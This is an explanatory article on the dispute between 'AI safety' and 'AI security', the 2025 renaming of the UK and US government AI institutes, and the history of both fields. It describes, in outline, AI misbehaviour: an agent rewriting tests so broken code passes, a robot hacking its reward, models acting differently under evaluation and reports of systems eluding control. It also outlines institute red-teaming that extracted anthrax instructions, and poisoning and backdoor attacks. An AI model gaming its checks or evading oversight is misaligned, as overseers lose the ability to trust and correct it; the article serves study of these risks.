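# "AI safety" and "AI security": the dispute over the words and the 2025 renaming of government institutes

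## The institutes and what was renamed

"AI safety" and "AI security" are two names for overlapping work on the harm that artificial intelligence can do. Roughly, "AI safety" comes from researchers who worried that AI systems might turn out to be harmful or uncontrollable on their own, and "AI security" comes from people who defend computers against attackers. In 2025, the United Kingdom and the United States each removed "safety" from the name of the public body that tests advanced AI for them.

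On 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the country's AI Safety Institute was now the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* says the new name reflects the institute's focus on AI risks that bear on security, such as weapons-making, cyber-attacks and fraud. On 3 June, the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced Lutnick's plan to turn the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a name that includes neither "safety" nor "security".

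The American body has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* used the new name on 12 October 2026. The change was probably a response to an executive order of 29 September 2026, in which President Trump told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) describes NASA hurrying to comply.

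Both institutes were originally abbreviated "AISI". The British one still is, because "Safety" and "Security" begin with the same letter, so "UK AISI" refers to it under either name. "US AISI" refers to the American institute up to June 2025, and "CAISI" to the same body after that. "CAISSI", with a second S, is the name used in autumn 2026.

### What an AI institute does

An AI institute of this kind is a team of technical specialists inside a government. They test frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time) and report their findings to ministers, officials and the developers.

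The Indian Express, carrying a New York Times report on UK AISI, describes one such test. Four specialists in a government building on Parliament Square asked a chatbot for the ingredients of anthrax, and it declined. They then used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts. Eventually it gave them a list of materials and equipment, with step-by-step instructions for making anthrax at home. The staff pass findings like this to the developer, which tries to repair the safeguard and reports back. The same team took about six hours to get hacking tips from what was then OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. The institute has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested. It publishes research but shares a good deal of its work only with certain agencies and companies.

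The institute's other main job is advising ministers. On 30 November 2026 the British government published a letter from the AI Security Institute (2026) to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the institute had briefed Burnham on the growing risks of AI, and he had then asked it to publish the letter. He also tasked the institute with publishing details of new international standards for discussion before the next meeting of the G20 group of large economies.

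The American institute began with a similar purpose. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) describes US AISI as an office for understanding and defining the risks of AI systems and giving guidance on reducing them. CAISI took over the testing and also became the AI industry's main point of contact in the federal government. It leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security, especially those related to cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also examines foreign systems, including GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026.

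Neither body is a regulator, and neither can ban a model. If UK AISI finds that a new model gives useful help to someone building a weapon, it can tell the developer and the Prime Minister, but it cannot issue orders. Members of Parliament objected to this lack of authority in November 2026. The Commons committee for business and science wants a new regulator, separate from UK AISI, with legal powers to pause high-risk training and to delay or prohibit a model's release, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Under the committee's scheme, UK AISI would supply the technical evidence, ministers would decide which risks society should accept, and the regulator would handle enforcement.

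### Where each one sits, and how it gets hold of models

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is part of the civil service. In October 2026, its website described it as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology with over 100 technical staff, some of them from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It works alongside the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on cyber security, and the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory.

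CAISI sits inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. The 2025 renaming did not move it. A week later, NIST (2025) told its outside advisers that the centre would "continue to operate within NIST". Its position is less clear now. In October 2026, CNA relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. In an Associated Press story that ABC News published a month later, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), two former officials said the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre had no permanent director at the time, and the head of NIST was filling in.

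To test a model before its release, an institute needs the developer's cooperation. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that UK AISI has no legal power to demand access and depends on the companies' goodwill, an arrangement they say has come under threat. So far, companies have given the institute substantial access. It advertises "priority access to top models" to potential recruits, and when Anthropic held back its Mythos model from the public in April 2026, UK AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive it for safety testing. The institute published findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. However, the companies do not tell the institute's researchers how they trained and built their top models.

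The American arrangement is also voluntary. CAISI signs agreements with developers. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let CAISI test models before and after release. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which provides for a wider voluntary framework for developers.

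A government needs no agreement with the developer to test a model whose weights (the numbers that training produces and that make the model work) have been published, because anyone can download it. UK AISI tested two such open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, for their skill at cyber-attacks and found that they performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, it had measured a gap of six to ten months.

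### Five terms

The models that count as *frontier models* change over time. Mythos was one in April 2026, and it will stop being one when enough newer models have overtaken it. There is no agreed line between frontier models and other models. Under the June 2026 order, a group of the National Security Agency, the cyber-defence agency CISA and the Treasury is to draw one for the American government using a secret benchmark, according to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*.

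An *evaluation* is a structured test of a model. It may measure how well the safeguards hold, as in the anthrax case, or what the model is capable of. For example, UK AISI had models from Anthropic and OpenAI attempt a 32-step attack on a corporate network. A skilled human hacker would usually need 20 hours for this, and the models could do it much more quickly. A model that recognises a test might behave differently during it, which would make the result a poor guide to what the model does elsewhere. UK AISI researches whether this happens.

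*Misuse* means that a person deliberately uses AI to do harm. Examples include a fraudster using a chatbot to write convincing letters from a bank, or someone using an image generator to make pictures of child sexual abuse. The model may be working as its developer intended, and the problem is the person giving it instructions.

*Alignment* is the task of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Suppose a programmer asks an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself) to repair software until it passes its tests, and the agent rewrites the tests so that the broken software passes. Nobody attacked the system or wanted a bad result, but the agent pursued something close to the request and missed its point. This is a nuisance with a small program, but it becomes a safety problem when the agent is more capable and has access to things that matter.

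*Loss of control* means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. In November 2026, Burnham gave the example of AI that improves itself with little or no human involvement, in ways that people cannot fully understand or be sure of controlling. He said the world might be approaching this. The Associated Press story also mentions alarming reports from earlier in 2026 of smaller episodes, in which AI systems eluded their makers' control.

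The most important distinction for the two words is between misuse and failures of alignment and control. Kyle (2025) made it in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee ten days after his Munich announcement, writing that risks might come from "malicious actors misusing AI models" but also "from the models themselves". The word "security" fits misuse, where there is an enemy to guard against, better than it fits a model that goes wrong without anyone's bad intent. UK AISI works on both, and its website lists "safeguards, alignment, and control" among the solutions it hopes to advance.

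### Dates

The AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of outside organisations that do research with NIST on how to measure and test AI, kept "safety" in its name for almost a year after the word was removed from US AISI's. The consortium's dates come from NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*. The dates for US AISI's founding and its director's appointment are less well supported than the rest because they come from a wiki, EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*.

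- November 2023: Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, announces the UK AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety.
- November 2023: The US government announces the US AI Safety Institute at the same summit.
- 2 November 2023: NIST gives public notice of the AI Safety Institute Consortium.
- January 2024: The consortium starts work.
- February 2024: Elizabeth Kelly becomes director of US AISI.
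- 14 February 2025: The UK AI Safety Institute becomes the AI Security Institute.
- 3 June 2025: Lutnick announces that US AISI will become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.
- 29 May 2026: NIST renames its consortium the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium.

The people who announced these names differed on whether the work would change too. Kyle said in February 2025 that the work of his institute "won't change", while Lutnick presented his renaming as a reform. FedScoop reported that NIST meant to keep some of the consortium's earlier work and change its scope. The third American name appears on the centre's web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The tasks listed there match the June 2025 list nearly word for word, except that "SI" replaces "AI" and the two mentions of one NIST laboratory are gone.

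## What engineers mean by safety and by security

Engineers used "safety" and "security" for two different jobs long before any government put either word on an AI institute. A safety engineer at a chemical plant worries about a valve that might stick. A security engineer at the same plant worries about someone who wants it to stick. People who carry the distinction over to AI usually rely on one of three criteria:

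- Intent: is the harm an accident or an attack?
- Direction of harm: does the system harm its surroundings, or do the surroundings harm the system?
- Way of reasoning: does the engineer ask how often things go wrong on average, or how badly they can go wrong at worst?

The criteria agree often enough that people rarely notice which one they are using, but they give different answers in some quite ordinary cases.

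*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) offers a framework to help the two fields understand each other. It compares safety and security on four points: what each protects, what sort of threat each assumes, how each frames its problems, and how governments and courts handle it. The framework is meant to describe how people have used the words, and the paper argues that anyone who manages AI risk should cover both, whatever definitions they prefer.

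### Accident or attack

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes the two terms by intent. It defines AI safety as an AI system's ability to avoid "unintended harmful outcomes" for people, institutions or their surroundings, even when there is uncertainty about what the system will receive as input, what its goals are, what it learned from or where it will be used. It defines AI security as the system's ability to remain "resilient against intentional attacks on its data, algorithms, or operations", so that it preserves "its confidentiality, integrity, and availability in the presence of adversarial actors".

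The traditional goals of computer security are confidentiality, integrity and availability. For an AI system, confidentiality means, for example, that outsiders cannot extract private records from its training data. Integrity means that nobody has tampered with the data or the model. Availability means that the system responds when its users need it, even if someone is flooding it with dummy requests.

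Lin and colleagues illustrate the difference with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line might garble it, so Alice attaches a checksum, a short number that anyone can calculate from the message. Bob repeats the calculation on the message he receives. In a simplified version, the checksum is the sum of the message's digits. Alice writes "pay 100" and attaches 1. If noise turns the message into "pay 140", Bob gets 5, sees that the numbers differ and asks her to send it again.

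The checksum doesn't protect against Eve, who intercepts the message and wants Bob to pay 900. She changes the message, works out the new sum and attaches 9, and Bob notices nothing. To stop her, Alice needs a message authentication code, which she calculates from the message and a secret key that only she and Bob know. Eve can still alter the message, but she cannot produce a matching code without the key. In Lin and colleagues' notation, Alice attaches a value S to the message m. S is CRC(m), a common kind of checksum, when the threat is noise, and MAC(m, k), an authentication code calculated with the key k, when the threat is Eve.

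Both tools tell Bob whether the message has changed. They differ only in what might have changed it. A better checksum would catch more errors caused by noise, but it still wouldn't stop Eve, because she can calculate it as easily as Alice can.

Intent is harder to establish in practice. Qi and colleagues describe a grey area in which casual users feed a system hostile input out of curiosity or for fun, and they give the failure of Microsoft's chatbot Tay as an example. Nobody can determine a person's motives from a log of prompts. The criterion of intent is even harder to apply when an AI agent attacks a computer system without being instructed to.

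### Which way the harm runs

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, approach AI from the field of critical systems, such as aircraft flight control, and use the words as engineers there do. Safety concerns the harm a system might do to its environment, and security concerns the harm the environment might do to the system. For an autopilot, the environment includes the rest of the aeroplane, the weather, the sensors and the people who interact with it. An autopilot that pitches the nose down without a command is a safety hazard, and a person who tampers with it is a security problem. Bloomfield and Rushby note that AI researchers use "safety" much more loosely, to cover many kinds of harm.

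If safety is about effects on the surroundings, nobody can judge it without knowing them. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers, but it assesses software only as part of a particular function in a particular aeroplane. By the same reasoning, "Is this language model safe?" has no complete answer until someone says where the model will work and what it will do there. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that this is awkward for general-purpose models, whose developers often do not know these things.

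Harm can also run in both directions in one incident. If a hacker takes over a self-driving car and it hits a pedestrian, the takeover harms the system and the crash harms its surroundings. Qi and colleagues conclude that security is often a precondition for safety. Britain's National Protective Security Authority uses the slogan "if it's not secure it's not safe". But security does not guarantee safety, because a perfectly secure car can still hit someone by mistake. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) similarly states that attacks on AI agents often lead to safety harms, but that safety also covers errors no attacker caused.

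### Average case or worst case

Qi and colleagues' other contrast is mathematical. Safety work tries to minimise the expected loss over ordinary inputs. Security work tries to minimise the largest loss that an adversary can cause. One way to write this in symbols is:

$$\text{Safety:}\quad \min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,[\ell(\theta,x)]$$

$$\text{Security:}\quad \min_{\theta}\ \max_{x\in A}\ \ell(\theta,x)$$

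The symbols mean the following:

- θ (theta) stands for everything about the system that its engineers can adjust, such as a model's weights.
- x is an input, such as a prompt.
- ℓ(θ, x) is the loss, a number for how bad the result is when a system with settings θ receives input x.
- D is the distribution of ordinary inputs, meaning how often each one turns up in normal use, and x ∼ D means that x comes from that distribution.
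- 𝔼 is the expected value, which is the average loss with common inputs counting for more than rare ones.
- A is the set of inputs that an adversary is able to send, and max over x ∈ A picks out the one that does the most damage.
- min over θ means choosing the settings that make the rest of the expression as small as possible.

Suppose a company runs a filter to stop a chatbot from giving dangerous answers. The filter receives 10 million prompts a day and fails on 1 in 1 million ordinary prompts, so the company should expect 10 accidental failures a day. If the loss is 1 when a dangerous answer gets through and 0 when it does not, the expected loss is 0.000001 per prompt.

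The company now issues a patch that removes 99% of the failing prompts. If the failing prompts were all equally common, the expected loss falls to 0.00000001 per prompt, which takes the number of failures from ten a day to 0.1. A safety engineer would be delighted with that. But an attacker who knows one of the remaining prompts still succeeds every time, so the largest loss is still 1. If the attacker sends that prompt a thousand times tomorrow, the filter will fail a thousand times, and the estimate of 0.1 will be badly wrong because it depends on inputs arriving as they did before.

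Security engineers distrust failure rates mainly because an adversary does not draw inputs at random from D, and records of past accidents are a poor guide to what a person will try next.

Taken literally, though, the security formula is too harsh to be much use, because a filter with one obscure hole scores the same as no filter at all. The result depends on which attacks the engineer includes in A. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), a standard work on training models to withstand attacks, therefore begins with an "attack model", which precisely defines the attacks the system should resist. *Robustifying Binary Classification to Adversarial Perturbation* (2020) allows the attacker to alter each training example only by a limited amount. It then adds up the worst loss for each example, so its formula still includes a sum over the data. Neither formula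 includes the attacker's effort. The patch may have made the search for a working prompt a hundred times longer, which would be a large practical benefit.

The two ways of reasoning also lead people to judge the same safeguard differently. In security research, one successful attack is often enough to discredit a defence. Qi and colleagues object to applying that standard to everything, because a safeguard that determined attackers can get round may still prevent much accidental harm. Their example is the watermark, a hidden mark that identifies text as machine-written. An attacker with enough information can always find another wording that means the same and carries no watermark, so a text watermark is a weak security measure. It still helps readers in the many cases where nobody is trying to remove it.

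Engineers cannot always improve safety and security at once. Adversarial training, which trains a model on attacks, makes it more robust in the worst case but can make it less accurate on ordinary inputs.

### Where the criteria disagree

The table applies the three criteria to four cases.

| Case | Intent | Direction of harm | Way of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A self-driving car misreads the road in a downpour and hits someone | safety | safety | safety |
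| A thief copies a model's weights | security | security | security |
| A tsunami floods a nuclear reactor | safety | security, until radiation escapes | security |
| A hacker disables a car's brakes and the car hits someone | security | security, then safety | security |

The tsunami is the hardest case to classify. It has no intentions, so by intent it belongs to safety. But it is the environment harming the system, and nuclear engineers plan for it by the worst case. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that these engineers agree on a set of "design basis events", such as the largest credible tsunami or the biggest projectile that might strike the building, and design the plant to cope with them. The equivalent for attackers is a "design basis threat". Aviation has similar safety rules, such as the rule that no single fault may lead to a catastrophe in a civil aircraft.

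Worst-case reasoning is common in safety engineering, so it cannot be what defines security. It is better seen as a habit that security engineers always need and safety engineers need when the stakes are high enough. Defining security as protection against intentional harm fits established usage best, since hardly anyone would call a sea wall a security measure.

That does not settle the matter for AI, because some careful writers prefer to separate the two terms by the direction of harm. Bloomfield and Rushby want "safety" to cover any unintended consequence that harms a system's environment, whether the cause is a fault inside the system or a "rogue user" outside it. Lin and colleagues class deliberate exploitation by a user as a security matter, so they would agree with Bloomfield and Rushby about what happened but label it differently.

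### Three meanings of "security"

Much of the confusion in AI policy has another cause, which is that "security" itself has at least three meanings.

*System security* means protecting an AI system, its data and its weights from attackers. Computer scientists usually mean this by "AI security", and Lin and colleagues' formal definition describes the same thing. *Security against misuse* means protecting people from those who use AI to do harm. *National security* means protecting the state and its institutions from hostile states, groups and strategic threats.

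A minister might say, "We must secure our most powerful AI so that criminals and hostile states cannot turn it against us." This combines three meanings of security, which call for different measures. "Secure our most powerful AI" suggests system security, such as guarding the weights against theft. "Criminals" suggests security against misuse, and "hostile states" and "us" suggest national security. Guarding the weights does not stop a fraudster with an ordinary paid account, and training the model to refuse the fraudster does not stop a spy who copies the weights from removing the refusals. Neither measure helps if the hostile state builds its own model.

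Specialists also use the word in more than one sense. Lin and colleagues, whose paper was meant to clear up this sort of confusion, define AI security as resilience to attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations. But in discussing chatbots, they list preventing deliberate misuse to produce disinformation as a security task. A propagandist who gets false stories from a chatbot just by asking for them has not attacked the system, so the paper is now using "security" to include protection against misuse.

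"Safety" has a similar problem. AI safety can mean preventing harm that an AI system causes without anyone intending it (the narrow sense) or preventing serious harm from AI of any origin, including deliberate misuse (the wide sense). Lin and colleagues use the narrow sense and criticize the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 for using the wide one. That report includes malicious use under safety and reserves "security" for resilience to "technical interference", such as cyber-attacks on the system or leaks of its source code. The fraudster is therefore a safety problem under the report's definition and a security problem under the one Lin and colleagues use.

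### Nuclear power, aviation and medical devices

Older industries have had to divide safety work from security work, mostly by intent. In the nuclear field, as Qi and colleagues report, safety means preventing accidents and unintended harm, while security means stopping malicious people from causing harm. Governments have handled the two separately in negotiations and treaties, and the rules on sharing information have developed differently. One practical reason is that a country can usually explain how it prevents accidents without much risk to itself, but explaining how it guards its sites may reveal where they are vulnerable. In 2023 the International Atomic Energy Agency nevertheless suggested that the two communities would benefit from working together more.

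Aviation has a similar split. Safety covers the standards aircraft must meet and the procedures crews must follow, while security covers passenger and cargo screening, reinforced cockpit doors and air police. The people who do these jobs have different training and answer to different parts of the system. Engineers can set numerical targets for safety, such as Bloomfield and Rushby's example of a probability of failure below one in a billion per hour, but no one could give a comparable figure for hijackings.

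A rule that mentions only safety or only security can leave a gap, as happened with medical devices. The US Food and Drug Administration already required manufacturers to manage the safety risks of their products, but in 2014 it had to issue guidance to make sure they considered cybersecurity, and in 2022 Congress passed a law requiring them to do so. An insulin pump can pass every test for accidental overdoses even if a stranger can reprogram it from across the room. Qi and colleagues see a risk of a similar gap in AI. Academics who call for "AI safety" regulations may assume that these cover attackers, while policymakers used to separating safety from security may leave attackers out.

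The distinction might also affect who is liable for harm. Qi and colleagues suggest that an American company that installed no safeguards could be liable if its model failed and caused harm. If the company followed best practice and users deliberately bypassed its safeguards, a court might find that the users' actions broke the causal link between the company and the harm. They are cautious because the law on AI liability is unsettled and there is no agreed best practice for resisting such attacks.

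Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet (2010), in *The SEMA referential framework*, found that the meanings of "safety" and "security" vary considerably from one context to another. This is a particular problem in protecting critical infrastructure, where several engineering disciplines have to work together. Even when people agree on the words, safety and security requirements may conflict. For example, a door should unlock itself in a fire but stay locked against a burglar. *Towards the Resolution of Safety and Security Conflicts* observes that safety engineers and cyber security specialists have complementary aims but different techniques, ways of assessing risk and professional cultures.

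### Languages with one word for both

Chinese *anquan*, Russian *bezopasnost*, German *Sicherheit* and Spanish *seguridad* each mean both safety and security. Qi and colleagues say that this mattered when the United States considered sharing nuclear techniques with other countries. American officials were often willing to share safety techniques but not security techniques, so they had to spell out the difference in translation. If American negotiators propose an agreement on "AI safety" and mean it to include security, their counterparts may be surprised, because the Americans have kept the two apart in other fields.

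In *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All *anquan* Is the Same"), Zhao (2026), who works on cyber security at Wuhan University, proposes that scientists and engineers reserve *anquan* for safety in Chinese and use *anbao* for security. *Anbao* is an existing word for protecting people and places. China's embassy in Peru, for example, uses it for a liaison arrangement with the Peruvian police. Zhao rejects *anfang*, another candidate, because Chinese speakers associate it with video surveillance and door locks.

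Zhao opens with the UK institute's change of name as proof that "safety" and "security" are not interchangeable in English. The example is slightly awkward because Zhao's engineering definition concentrates on protecting systems and assets from threats, whereas the risks the British government named, such as weapons-making and fraud, are largely harms to people from those who use AI.

A better illustration is Zhao's hypothetical review of a self-driving car. The manufacturer claims to have dealt with every dangerous situation it identified. An attacker then bypasses the check on software updates and installs one that changes how the car perceives the road. This security failure invalidates the safety claim. Zhao fears that if the reviewers have only the phrase "*anquan* problem", they may ask whether the list of dangerous situations is complete and never ask who might tamper with the updates.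 That seems plausible, but having a second word would not guarantee that they asked about tampering. American regulators had both words and still needed new guidance to make sure that medical device makers considered hackers.

Zhao considers three objections and finds the strongest to be that established usage cannot change. *Anquan* is already in China's laws, technical standards, textbooks and professional qualifications. Zhao replies that none of these need renaming. Authors can cite a law or standard by its official title and use *anbao* in their own analysis, starting with new papers, courses and project documents. Zhao also argues that entrenchment makes the problem more urgent, because ambiguity is harder to correct in forms and databases than in conversation. The new word will spread if it proves useful and disappear if it doesn't. This is a reasonable answer, though readers would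 see both *anquan* and *anbao* used for the same thing for years.

Another objection is that *anbao* does not sound like a computing term. Zhao concedes this but points out that "firewall", "sandbox" and "cloud" did not at first either. The word's association with public protection may even help, since an attack on a car or a power station is more than an internal IT matter.

The last objection is that safety and security are so intertwined that there is no point in separating them. Zhao compares them to causes, symptoms and treatments in medicine, which doctors need to tell apart even though they affect one another. Engineers already study how security failures undermine safety, and they call this "security-informed safety". Chinese uses *anquan* for both words, so a translator has to render the term as something like "*anquan*-informed *anquan*".

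## How two research communities named their work

AI researchers adopted the words "safety" and "security" for their own reasons, not simply because aviation and nuclear power used them. "AI safety" began as a name for the fear that a future machine might be too intelligent to control. "AI security" came from people who had watched spammers get past their filters.

### From superintelligence to a cleaning robot

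Lin and colleagues trace the older meaning of "AI safety" to the mid-2000s, when a small group of writers discussed how people could control artificial general intelligence (a hypothetical system with abilities as broad as a person's) and keep it beneficial. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, name Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky as the founders of this tradition. Bostrom argued that the outcome might be wonderful or catastrophic, so researchers should solve alignment before anyone builds such a system. Yudkowsky argued that any superintelligence made with current methods would escape control and kill everyone. In both arguments, the danger comes from the system itself rather than from criminals or spies.

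In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) applied the term to the practical problem of accidents, by which they meant unintended, harmful behaviour that results from bad design. They noted that public discussions often called the effort to reduce such accidents "AI safety", and they used that name in their title.

Their running example is an office cleaning robot, which can go wrong in five ways:

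- It knocks over a vase because that is the quickest route to the mess (a negative side effect).
- It switches off its own camera, because its designers reward it for seeing no mess (reward hacking).
- It throws away someone's phone, because asking people about every object would take too long (a failure of scalable oversight).
- It tries out a wet mop on an electrical socket (unsafe exploration).
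- It uses habits from the office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous (distributional shift, meaning that the robot's surroundings no longer resemble its training).

The vase problem is hard to solve. An obvious remedy is to penalise the robot for changing its surroundings. The penalty could be the distance $d(s_i, s_0)$ between the office's current state $s_i$ and its starting state $s_0$. But the robot would then also resist changes that other people make, since a colleague who moves a chair increases the penalty too. Amodei and colleagues therefore consider comparing the future the robot brings about with the future in which it does nothing. This works better, but if the robot is carrying a heavy box, doing nothing means dropping it.

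This definition covers any harmful result that the designers did not want, from a broken vase to a catastrophe. It excludes deliberate wrongdoing, such as a thief copying the robot's software or a burglar ordering an obedient robot to steal a safe. Amodei and colleagues acknowledged this limit, saying they strongly supported work on "privacy, security, fairness, economics, and policy" but were writing about another class of problem.

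They also had a tactical reason for choosing such a modest robot. Much of the public discussion had been about superintelligence, which they thought led to imprecise speculation, and they thought it would be more productive to discuss practical problems in existing machine learning. The older concerns remained in smaller form, though. Roytburg and Miller match the vase to Bostrom's machine that turns everything into paperclips, and reward hacking to Yudkowsky's stories of deceptive machines. Overseeing the robot with little human effort is a small version of supervising something cleverer than its supervisors.

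The earlier meaning of "AI safety" remained in use after *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) calls that paper a landmark and works through its five problems, but still describes AI safety as a field about the long-term risks of artificial general intelligence.

### Attackers join the safety agenda

In September 2021, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues) defined machine learning (ML) safety much more broadly, as research on "making the adoption of ML more beneficial", with an emphasis on long-term risks and on rare, extreme events. This definition doesn't mention intent.

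They divided the field into four parts, and attackers appear in three of them:

- Robustness means withstanding unusual events, but also adversaries, such as someone who disguises malicious software to get it past a detector.
- Monitoring includes spotting malicious users and finding backdoors, which are hidden faults that an adversary plants during training. For example, a face-recognition gate might work perfectly except that it opens for anyone wearing a particular piece of jewellery.
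- Alignment is mostly about goals that are hard to specify, as in 2016.
- Systemic safety covers the surroundings in which people run AI systems, including the use of machine learning to detect intruders and repair insecure code.

The paper thus includes system security and security against misuse in "safety". Its passage on systemic safety even covers protecting models that are too dangerous to spread, which would need to run on secure computers.

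The change is easiest to see in the neighbouring subjects that each paper sets aside. The 2016 paper lists privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy. The 2021 paper lists policy, privacy, fairness and ethics, and includes security in its own scope. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) also describes the 2021 scope as wider, and attributes this to the questions about monitoring and systemic effects. Including adversaries looks at least as important, because it ended the restriction to accidents.

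The authors' backgrounds may help explain this. John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt worked on both papers. Nicholas Carlini, who joined them for the second, specialised in attacks on machine learning and had helped break several published defences.

Hendrycks and colleagues also had a technical argument for treating attacks as a safety problem. Suppose engineers train one network to score how well an AI agent is behaving, and then train the agent to get the highest score it can. The scoring network will have errors, and training rewards the agent for finding them, just as a spammer benefits from finding the errors in a filter. The scoring network therefore has to survive the same kind of search for weaknesses, even though no person is attacking it. If this is right, preventing such reward hacking requires the tools that security researchers developed against human opponents.

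That is a strong reason for safety researchers to study attacks, but a weaker reason to call all such work "safety", and it does not cover detecting intruders on a network. Hendrycks and colleagues include intrusion detection on the simpler grounds that an AI system runs alongside ordinary software, and whoever takes over the software may take over the system.

In a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Hendrycks and a co-author explained that the 2021 paper was written for academics, many of whom would not have welcomed a full discussion of existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad. The post then discussed many of the same research areas in relation to existential risk. So in both 2016 and 2021, researchers who took extreme risks seriously described "safety" in terms that other machine learning researchers could accept. Their definitions are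 therefore an imperfect guide to what worried them most, though that does not make the definitions insincere.

### Governments adopt the word

Governments adopted "AI safety" in its broad sense in 2023. The Bletchley Declaration, which countries issued after that year's summit in Britain, warned of "particular safety risks" at the frontier of AI, including misuse, problems of control and cybersecurity risks. The US AI Safety Institute's purpose covered almost every risk from advanced AI. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) quotes that purpose as advancing "the understanding and mitigation of risks of advanced AI".

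*What Is AI Safety?* treats this statement as one version of a conception that is nearly universal among safety researchers. Its other examples include definitions from the 2016 paper, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (a research centre at Georgetown University) and Wikipedia. These definitions are similar but differ on deliberate misuse. Georgetown's concerns the causes of "unintended behavior", while Wikipedia's covers "accidents, misuse, or other harmful consequences", so only Wikipedia's would count fraud committed with a chatbot as a safety problem.

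The American government did not use the word "safety" consistently either. NIST, which housed the US AI Safety Institute, had published a framework for managing AI risk in 2023. Qi and colleagues point out that it lists safety and security as two separate characteristics of trustworthy AI. The framework refers readers to fields such as transport and healthcare for guidance on safety, and to NIST's cybersecurity framework for guidance on security. The institute's work was broader than what the framework classed as safety.

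The fullest statement of the wide sense is Yoshua Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, led 96 experts in writing it, at the request of the countries that had met at Bletchley. Its definition of safety, as quoted by Lin and colleagues, includes preventing AI from "being used for nefarious purposes", which covers fraud, fake images, cyber-attacks and biological weapons. The report's section on risks also includes unreliable systems, bias and loss of control, as well as "systemic" risks such as unemployment, damage to the environment, loss of privacy and copyright infringement.

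*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is narrower than the previous edition. It concentrates on "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It drops bias, the environment, privacy and copyright, the topics nearest to AI ethics, partly to complement the work of a new United Nations panel. It keeps all three main categories of risk: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. These still include cyber-attacks, weapons and loss of control. The 2026 edition therefore keeps the part of the wide sense of "safety" that matters most for this dispute, protection against people who mean harm.

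Roytburg and Miller, writing between the two editions, complained that international reports on AI safety largely neglected bias and fairness. Their complaint fits the 2026 edition better than the earlier one, which at least had a section on bias.

The British institute helped to run the secretariat for both editions of the AI safety report, as the AI Safety Institute in January 2025 and as the AI Security Institute in February 2026. Other international documents also mix the words. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* has the subtitle "International Scientific Priorities for Building a Trustworthy, Reliable and Secure AI Ecosystem", and its safety agenda includes both developing secure systems and assessing loss of control.

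### The other history: spam filters to language models

The people who study attacks on AI had less trouble with their name, because their problem looked like ordinary computer security from the start. In the 2000s, many email providers used spam filters that learned from examples. A simple filter gives each word a weight based on how often it appears in spam and in normal mail, then adds up the weights. A spammer who works this out can pad an advertisement for pills with harmless words until the total looks normal. The provider then retrains the filter on the padded messages, and the spammer changes the padding.

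The same idea applies to other classifiers. Qi and colleagues use the term "evasion attack" for an input altered to make a model go wrong, and cite 2013 work by Biggio and colleagues. Around the same time, researchers found that they could make a neural network put an image in the wrong category by changing it so slightly that a person would hardly notice. They called these altered images adversarial examples. The finding was more surprising than padded spam because the networks were very good at recognising ordinary images and had shown no sign of the weakness.

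Other attacks followed, aimed at different stages of a model's development and use. In data poisoning, an attacker slips bad examples into the training data. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that this became easier because developers increasingly train on text and images from the open internet, where anyone can post. In a membership inference attack, the attacker uses only a model's predictions to work out whether a particular record was in its training data. That can be damaging if the data came from, say, a clinic. By 2023, researchers were extracting long passages of training data word for word from commercial chatbots.

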